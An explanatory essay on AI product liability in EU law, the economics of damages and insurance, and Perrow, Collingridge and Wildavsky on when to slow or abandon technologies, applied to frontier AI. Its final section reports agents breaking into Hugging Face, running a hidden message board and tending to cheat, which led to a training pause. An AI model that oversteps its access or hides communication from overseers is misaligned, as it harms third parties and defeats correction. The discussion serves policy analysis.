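Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey published a few months before the deadline, lists three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Matheson's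 *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had still not published a draft in early December.

If Anna's country is late in writing the directive into national law, she generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Most software already in use will stay under the old rules at first, though Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules.

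The German law goes further than the directive on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that courts can also order evidence from outsiders to the case, such as suppliers and software providers. An independent expert can examine source code or training data before the other side sees it. If Anna sued only the monitoring company, a court order could help her get the messaging company's records. But outsiders may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court can't presume a defect because an outsider doesn't provide evidence.

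Britain is considering similar changes. The Law Commission's consultation *Product liability*, which opened in October 2026, proposes treating AI systems as products. It also suggests a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for claims that are exceptionally hard to prove.

### The directive Esposito cited

Esposito cited a different EU proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, as an example of control without transparency. On her reading, the EU would stop requiring companies to make opaque algorithms transparent. Instead, courts would presume causation, and companies would have to explain convincingly that they had done everything necessary to avoid the harm. This requirement fits her view of explanation as communication.

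According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the proposal would have let courts presume the causal link only after the victim had established the other elements of a claim, such as fault. Courts could also have ordered companies to release technical documentation, so a company's account of its own conduct could have been checked against its records.

The European Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It approved the withdrawal in July and published it in October (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). In October 2026 a commissioner, Jozef Síkela, told the European Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*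 (Stanciuc, 2026) also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. American criticism of European regulation may have had some influence, but according to Verfassungsblog the proposal was already in trouble.

Some members of the Parliament want it back. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, argues that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replies that the Act already provides a full set of rules. Benifei's point is hard to dismiss, but the Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap and would cover most of Anna's claim against the software companies.

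Italy has introduced some of the abandoned ideas on its own. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, under which courts can order the disclosure of an AI system's logs and presume a causal link if the damage derives from a breach of the AI Act. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for AI in medical devices until August 2028, so a patient may have few breaches to cite before then. A third party who withholds evidence risks a penalty of at most €10,000, which a large company might prefer to pay.

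Esposito also cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which remains in force and gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions about them. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

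This ruling supports Esposito's view that people need an intelligible explanation more than they need the algorithm, but not her further claim that the explanation can rest on different information from what the machine used. The right to contest a decision also helps only people who know about it in time to change it, and Anna never knew that a program had discarded her alert.

### Does liability make companies careful?

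Suppose the monitoring company pays €1 million a year in damages, and extra testing would cost €300,000 and halve the number of injuries. The tests would save the company €500,000 a year in damages, leaving it €200,000 better off. The regulator doesn't need to know which tests to require, or even why patients are being injured. Damages are a form of control by effects. The company has to pay for the harm, so it looks for the cheapest way to reduce it.

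Liability works poorly if the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Suppose a company has assets of €10 million and a 1 per cent chance each year of doing €1 billion of damage. A safeguard costing €1 million would halve that chance and prevent €5 million of expected damage a year. But the company can't lose more than its assets, so the safeguard would save it only €50,000 a year, and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

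Compulsory insurance for the whole €1 billion could change this, because the premium would reflect the full risk. Insurers can also demand precautions, as some nineteenth-century boiler insurers did by inspecting the boilers they covered. However, insurers need enough evidence to set a price, and there is little for a new and changing technology. The cover required by law also tends to fall far short of the worst case. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant had to hold financial security of ¥120 billion, but compensation has exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the Japanese state had to arrange most of the funding.

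Small losses create the opposite problem. If a faulty program costs a million people €5 each, hardly anyone will go to court, and the company may keep most of the €5 million unless the victims can sue as a group. Damages that come late also give weak feedback, because a company may have closed by the time anyone notices the harm. Claims under the Product Liability Directive normally expire after 10 years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear.

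When harm comes from several systems interacting, sharing the damages can also leave each party with too little reason to prevent it. Suppose Anna's hospital and the two companies expect to pay €900,000 a year in damages, split equally, and any one of them could fix the problem for €400,000. The fix is worthwhile for the group, but whoever pays for it saves only €300,000. They could split the cost, though this is much more realistic for three organisations that know about the problem than for 50 that don't. Making one of them pay all the damages, as nuclear law does, gives it a reason to fix the problem or negotiate with the others.

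Liability rules may also fail to cover harm that occurs during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible before a product is released. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a law that also covers development and testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

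### Blaming the nearest person

Anna's hospital might blame the night nurse for not checking on her. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". She compared a human operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. Babcock & Wilcox's account of Three Mile Island is an early example.

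In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture and noted that its system had no adequate way to keep drivers attentive.

Some operators, however, are careless. Uber had hired the driver to watch the road, and she could have braked if she had been watching it. A rule that excused every operator would remove one reason to pay attention and would be unfair to those who do their jobs well.

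The reply is convincing only when the operator had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The driver could see the road, but Anna's nurse had no alert until 5:00. An operator's fault also doesn't excuse whoever designed a task that people predictably do badly, such as watching a machine for hours in case it makes a rare mistake.

The details of a law can shift blame toward or away from the person using an AI system. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have covered damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system had only advised the person who decided. A company could have tried to avoid liability by requiring a nurse to click "approve" on every recommendation. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have closed this loophole by following an earlier ruling on credit scores, which treats a score as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.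 The Product Liability Directive handles this better, since a nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective program owes the patient.

Some countries compensate patients without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays people injured by medical treatment but generally bars them from suing for compensation. Anna would still have to show that treatment, or a failure to treat her in time, had caused her injury, but not which program or person was responsible. The software companies would also have less to fear from mistakes, so the government would need another way to make them fix their mistakes.

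## When should a technology be slowed or given up?

Having to pay damages can make companies more careful, but they pay only after the harm, and the worst accidents would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Perrow therefore argued that society should give up some technologies. Critics of such caution replied that people make technologies safe by using them, and that doing without them also causes deaths.

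### Perrow's three groups

At the end of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow ranked technologies by how catastrophic their accidents could be and how much it would cost to get the same benefits another way, then sorted them into three groups.

| Recommendation | Technologies | Perrow's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | The risks outweigh any reasonable benefits |
| Restrict | Some marine transport, genetic engineering | Society needs the first and expects a lot from the second, but could run fewer risks with both |
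| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, airlines, air traffic control, mining, fossil-fuel power stations, cars | They already correct themselves to some extent, and modest efforts would improve them further |

The ranking depended heavily on who would be hurt. A 1985 review of the book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes Perrow's four classes of victim: operators, other staff and users such as passengers, bystanders, and finally fetuses and future generations. He left operators out of the ranking and counted an accident as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100 passengers. The last two classes concerned him most, because they could include far more people, who gain less from the risk and often don't know about it. On this scale, a reactor that has never killed anyone ranks above a mine that kills a few workers every year.

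Perrow thought that solar power and safer coal plants could replace nuclear power, though he accepted that the change would seriously disrupt the economy. He also rejected the argument that strict rules on genetic engineering would let Japan overtake the United States. He thought the public would get the same benefits whichever country's firms sold the products. He admitted that his weighing of costs and benefits was impressionistic.

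### How the ranking has held up

Perrow thought airlines should be tolerated, but he expected little improvement in their safety. He wrote that they had failed to improve their safety record, even though their profits depended on safety. In 2024 the statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, making it about 18 times lower. Perrow was right to class airlines as self-correcting, but much too pessimistic about how much safer they would become.

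His verdict on nuclear power looks weaker. *Normal Accidents* came out two years before Chernobyl, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares nuclear power's death toll since then with coal's. It puts projected radiation deaths among the public at zero for Three Mile Island and close to zero for Fukushima. It attributes about 50 deaths to the Fukushima evacuation, but later Japanese counts of deaths linked to the evacuation and its aftermath exceed 2,000. For Chernobyl, the article gives about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 later deaths from cancer. A World Health Organization projection that covered more people put the cancer deaths at about 9,000. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

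Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power about 0.03. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the EU use in a year. The nuclear figure includes only some of the cancers projected for Chernobyl, but adding 9,000 deaths would raise it to just 0.1 or so.

Perrow missed this difference because he counted accidents but not routine harm. Ohio University's *Book Review* points out that his definition of catastrophic potential excluded the fumes and greenhouse gases from fossil fuels, which power stations release in normal operation. A country that had replaced its reactors with coal plants in 1984 would probably have lost more lives. Solar and wind power are far cheaper now, so a country giving up its reactors today could use them instead of coal.

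Perrow could reply that average death rates don't measure the worst that could happen. Chernobyl forced about 350,000 people to move, and at Fukushima the wind carried most of the radioactive material out to sea. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) still held that some systems were "just too dangerous to exist".

The American record is too short to settle how likely a serious nuclear accident is. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50 per cent or more, but none had happened in the United States by 2025. If the chance had been 50 per cent in each 20-year period, there would have been a 25 per cent chance of 40 years without such an accident. The estimate was probably too high, but the country may just have been lucky.

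Perrow thought that accidents at chemical plants would normally kill hundreds of bystanders, but the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands in the year his book appeared.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Perrow judged technologies that people had used for years. The British researcher David Collingridge also considered what to do earlier, and in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time people know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, when people understood what car traffic did to air and cities, many homes, shops and jobs were already in places that only drivers could easily reach.

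Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem. His advice usually means keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's main examples of an inflexible technology. A nuclear station takes years to build, costs a great deal before it produces anything, and depends on special facilities such as enrichment plants. Collingridge also thought that energy planners were caught in a "hedging circle". They feared shortages, so they assumed that demand would grow quickly and built large power stations. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more electricity, which made the forecast seem right.

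Suppose planners expect to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. One large station would cost €3 billion. Ten small ones, which they can build one after another, would cost €3.6 billion. If the forecast is right, the large station saves €600 million. But if demand grows by only 300 megawatts, planners who chose small stations can stop after three, having spent €1.08 billion, which is €1.92 billion less than the large station would have cost. If this is the only way the forecast could be wrong, the small stations are cheaper on average when the chance of error is above about 24 per cent.

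If planners are fairly sure of the demand, Collingridge's advice makes electricity more expensive for no gain. It also assumes the people in charge want to be able to change course, whereas governments often liked nuclear power because it was large and centralised. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge didn't explain how to identify the people a technology would affect, or how to make sure they had any influence.

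The dilemma is also less general than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may burn fuel differently, but chemists already know what its exhaust gases do, so regulators don't have to wait until people are hurt before they act. According to the article, control is harder when the mechanism of harm is new, when the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

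### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* objecting to calls for an end to nuclear power. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people can't do anything new if they may only do things whose results they know in advance. That rule would have ruled out the steam engine. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones are safer because people used the first ones and found their faults.

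Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to recover from them afterwards. People can imagine endless dangers, but only a few ever occur. A society that guards against all of them uses up money and effort that it will need when something unexpected happens. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in which resilience is usually the better strategy.

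He also insisted that caution harms some people. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and regulators require two more years of trials. During the delay, 2,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the trials will reveal a side effect that would otherwise have killed 5,000 people, they save 500 lives on average, and the delay does more harm than good. If the side effect would have killed 50,000, the trials save 5,000 on average and are well worth the delay. Regulators tend to hear much more about people whom a drug has harmed than about people who died waiting for one.

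Wildavsky extended the point to the cost of regulation in general, because richer people can afford better food, housing and medical care. CEI, an American group that campaigns against regulation, writes in *Risks in the Modern World* that his minimum test for a safety rule is whether it saves more people than it kills. The test is reasonable but hard to apply. Richer people do live longer, but that doesn't show how many deaths a particular rule causes, which depends largely on who pays for it and what they would have done with the money.

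Wildavsky and Collingridge agreed on a lot, although their conclusions sound opposed. Both thought that people learn mainly from mistakes and that a society should not depend on one technology. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate energy supply. The two men differed mostly in emphasis. Wildavsky encouraged people to try things, while Collingridge wanted them to check first that the harm from a mistake would be tolerable.

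### When one mistake is final

Trial and error fails if nobody can recover from the error. Suppose each trial of a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible disaster. Over 100 trials, the chance of disaster is about 63 per cent. People may have learned nothing from the successful trials before it except to feel safe.

Wildavsky accepted this limit. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. *Searching for Safety* also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

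So the dispute is partly about which errors a society can recover from. Nuclear power has so far been closer to Wildavsky's picture, since the industry survived three well-known accidents and changed its designs and training afterwards. Nuclear weapons, which Perrow argued should be abandoned, are different because a war that began with a false alarm could kill too many people to be acceptable as a way of learning. But no government can easily give up its weapons alone, so the drawbacks of abandoning them are much greater than those of replacing nuclear power with another source of electricity.

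### Three tests for frontier AI

Catastrophic potential, reversibility and the cost of alternatives are also useful tests for frontier AI, the most capable AI models. These models have the broad, poorly defined capabilities that *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes as hard to manage.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that an AI system's potential for catastrophe depends heavily on what it is connected to. A model in a closed setting can do only limited damage. But if AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres on which other AI runs, one fault could spread to many services. They also warn that many products share the same underlying model and therefore its defects. They rely largely on analogies with power grids, financial markets and pandemics, which give governments good reason to take the danger seriously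 but don't establish how likely it is.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded. Even a model that the company can switch off becomes harder to give up once customers have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

If a new model is delayed, people can often keep using the previous one, so they lose only the improvement between the two. That loss may be small for a program that drafts letters and large for one that helps to find medicines. Perrow's reply about Japanese products is less convincing here, because a country gains nothing from a rival's better cyberweapon, though patients can benefit from a foreign medicine.

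These tests support different verdicts for different frontier AI systems. An AI agent with no access to outside systems fits Perrow's "tolerate" group fairly well. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that can attack computer networks and that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw it if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

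Kolt and colleagues see a version of Collingridge's dilemma in AI. By the time regulators understand what a system can do, it may be too late to act effectively. New abilities can also appear suddenly, so a regulator who checks once a year could miss them. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that AI would be unable to solve the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, for several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models.

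They make three proposals:

- Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. Since people can't review everything by hand, this may require automated monitoring, despite its own risks.
- Rules should change as new information arrives.
- Regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For example, they could tighten a safety standard when interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, suggest a dangerous ability.

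The third proposal depends on how harm grows. Suppose a fault costs €1 million in its first month and the monthly cost then doubles each month. Over ten months, the total is €1.023 billion. A restriction that prevents this harm costs €10 million a month, or €100 million over the same period. The restriction is worthwhile on average if there is more than about a 10 per cent chance that the fault is real. But if the monthly cost rises by only €1 million each month, the total is €55 million, and the restriction isn't worthwhile even if the fault is certainly real.

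Kolt and colleagues use this difference to defend a limited precautionary principle, under which people may have to prove that a risky activity is safe before they start it. They would apply it where harm is likely to spread quickly through connected systems, whereas the losses from early action, they say, often only add up over time. Wildavsky would question that, because a useful technology can also spread quickly and lead to further inventions, so the losses from delaying it may grow each year. The argument therefore supports short or narrow restrictions better than long bans.

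Changeable rules have a weakness too. Kolt and colleagues cite the October 2023 US executive order on AI as an example of adaptable rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also note that the main AI rules don't specify what information should lead to a change. They see advantages in this openness, since nobody can list every contingency, but it also lets an official who doesn't want to act keep asking for more evidence. A few fixed triggers for a temporary restriction, with discretion over what happens next, would make such delay harder.

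### Pausing because of an effect or a cause

A technology can be paused because someone has observed a bad effect or because someone knows of a dangerous cause. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed off Indonesia after software responding to a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed its nose down. American regulators soon suspected the software, and an internal analysis estimated that it could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. Despite knowing of this cause, they let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346, and within days authorities around the world grounded the aircraft, well before investigators had finished their work.

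Regulators can pause a technology because of its effects without knowing the cause, but they usually do so after some harm. It is also hard to know when to end the pause. The American authorities let the 737 MAX fly again after 20 months, when Boeing had changed the software and the authorities had tested the changes. If nobody had found the cause of the crashes, the authorities would have had no clear way to tell whether the aircraft was safe.

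OpenAI had a similar problem when it paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Engineers can close the channel that the agents used to communicate and check that it is closed, but confirming that a model has lost a tendency to cheat is much harder. Suppose the agents attempt a break-in once in 1,000 test runs on average. Even if the pause has changed nothing, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 runs will pass without an attempt. That chance falls to 5 per cent with about 3,000 runs.

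The best time to pause is often when an effect has appeared but hasn't yet hurt anyone. OpenAI had such a chance in late May 2026, when a team first noticed the agents' message board. The 30-minute rule that the company later introduced for serious alerts applies the precautionary principle on a small scale, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The rule is easier to defend against Wildavsky's objection than a ban, since a false alarm only delays the work.
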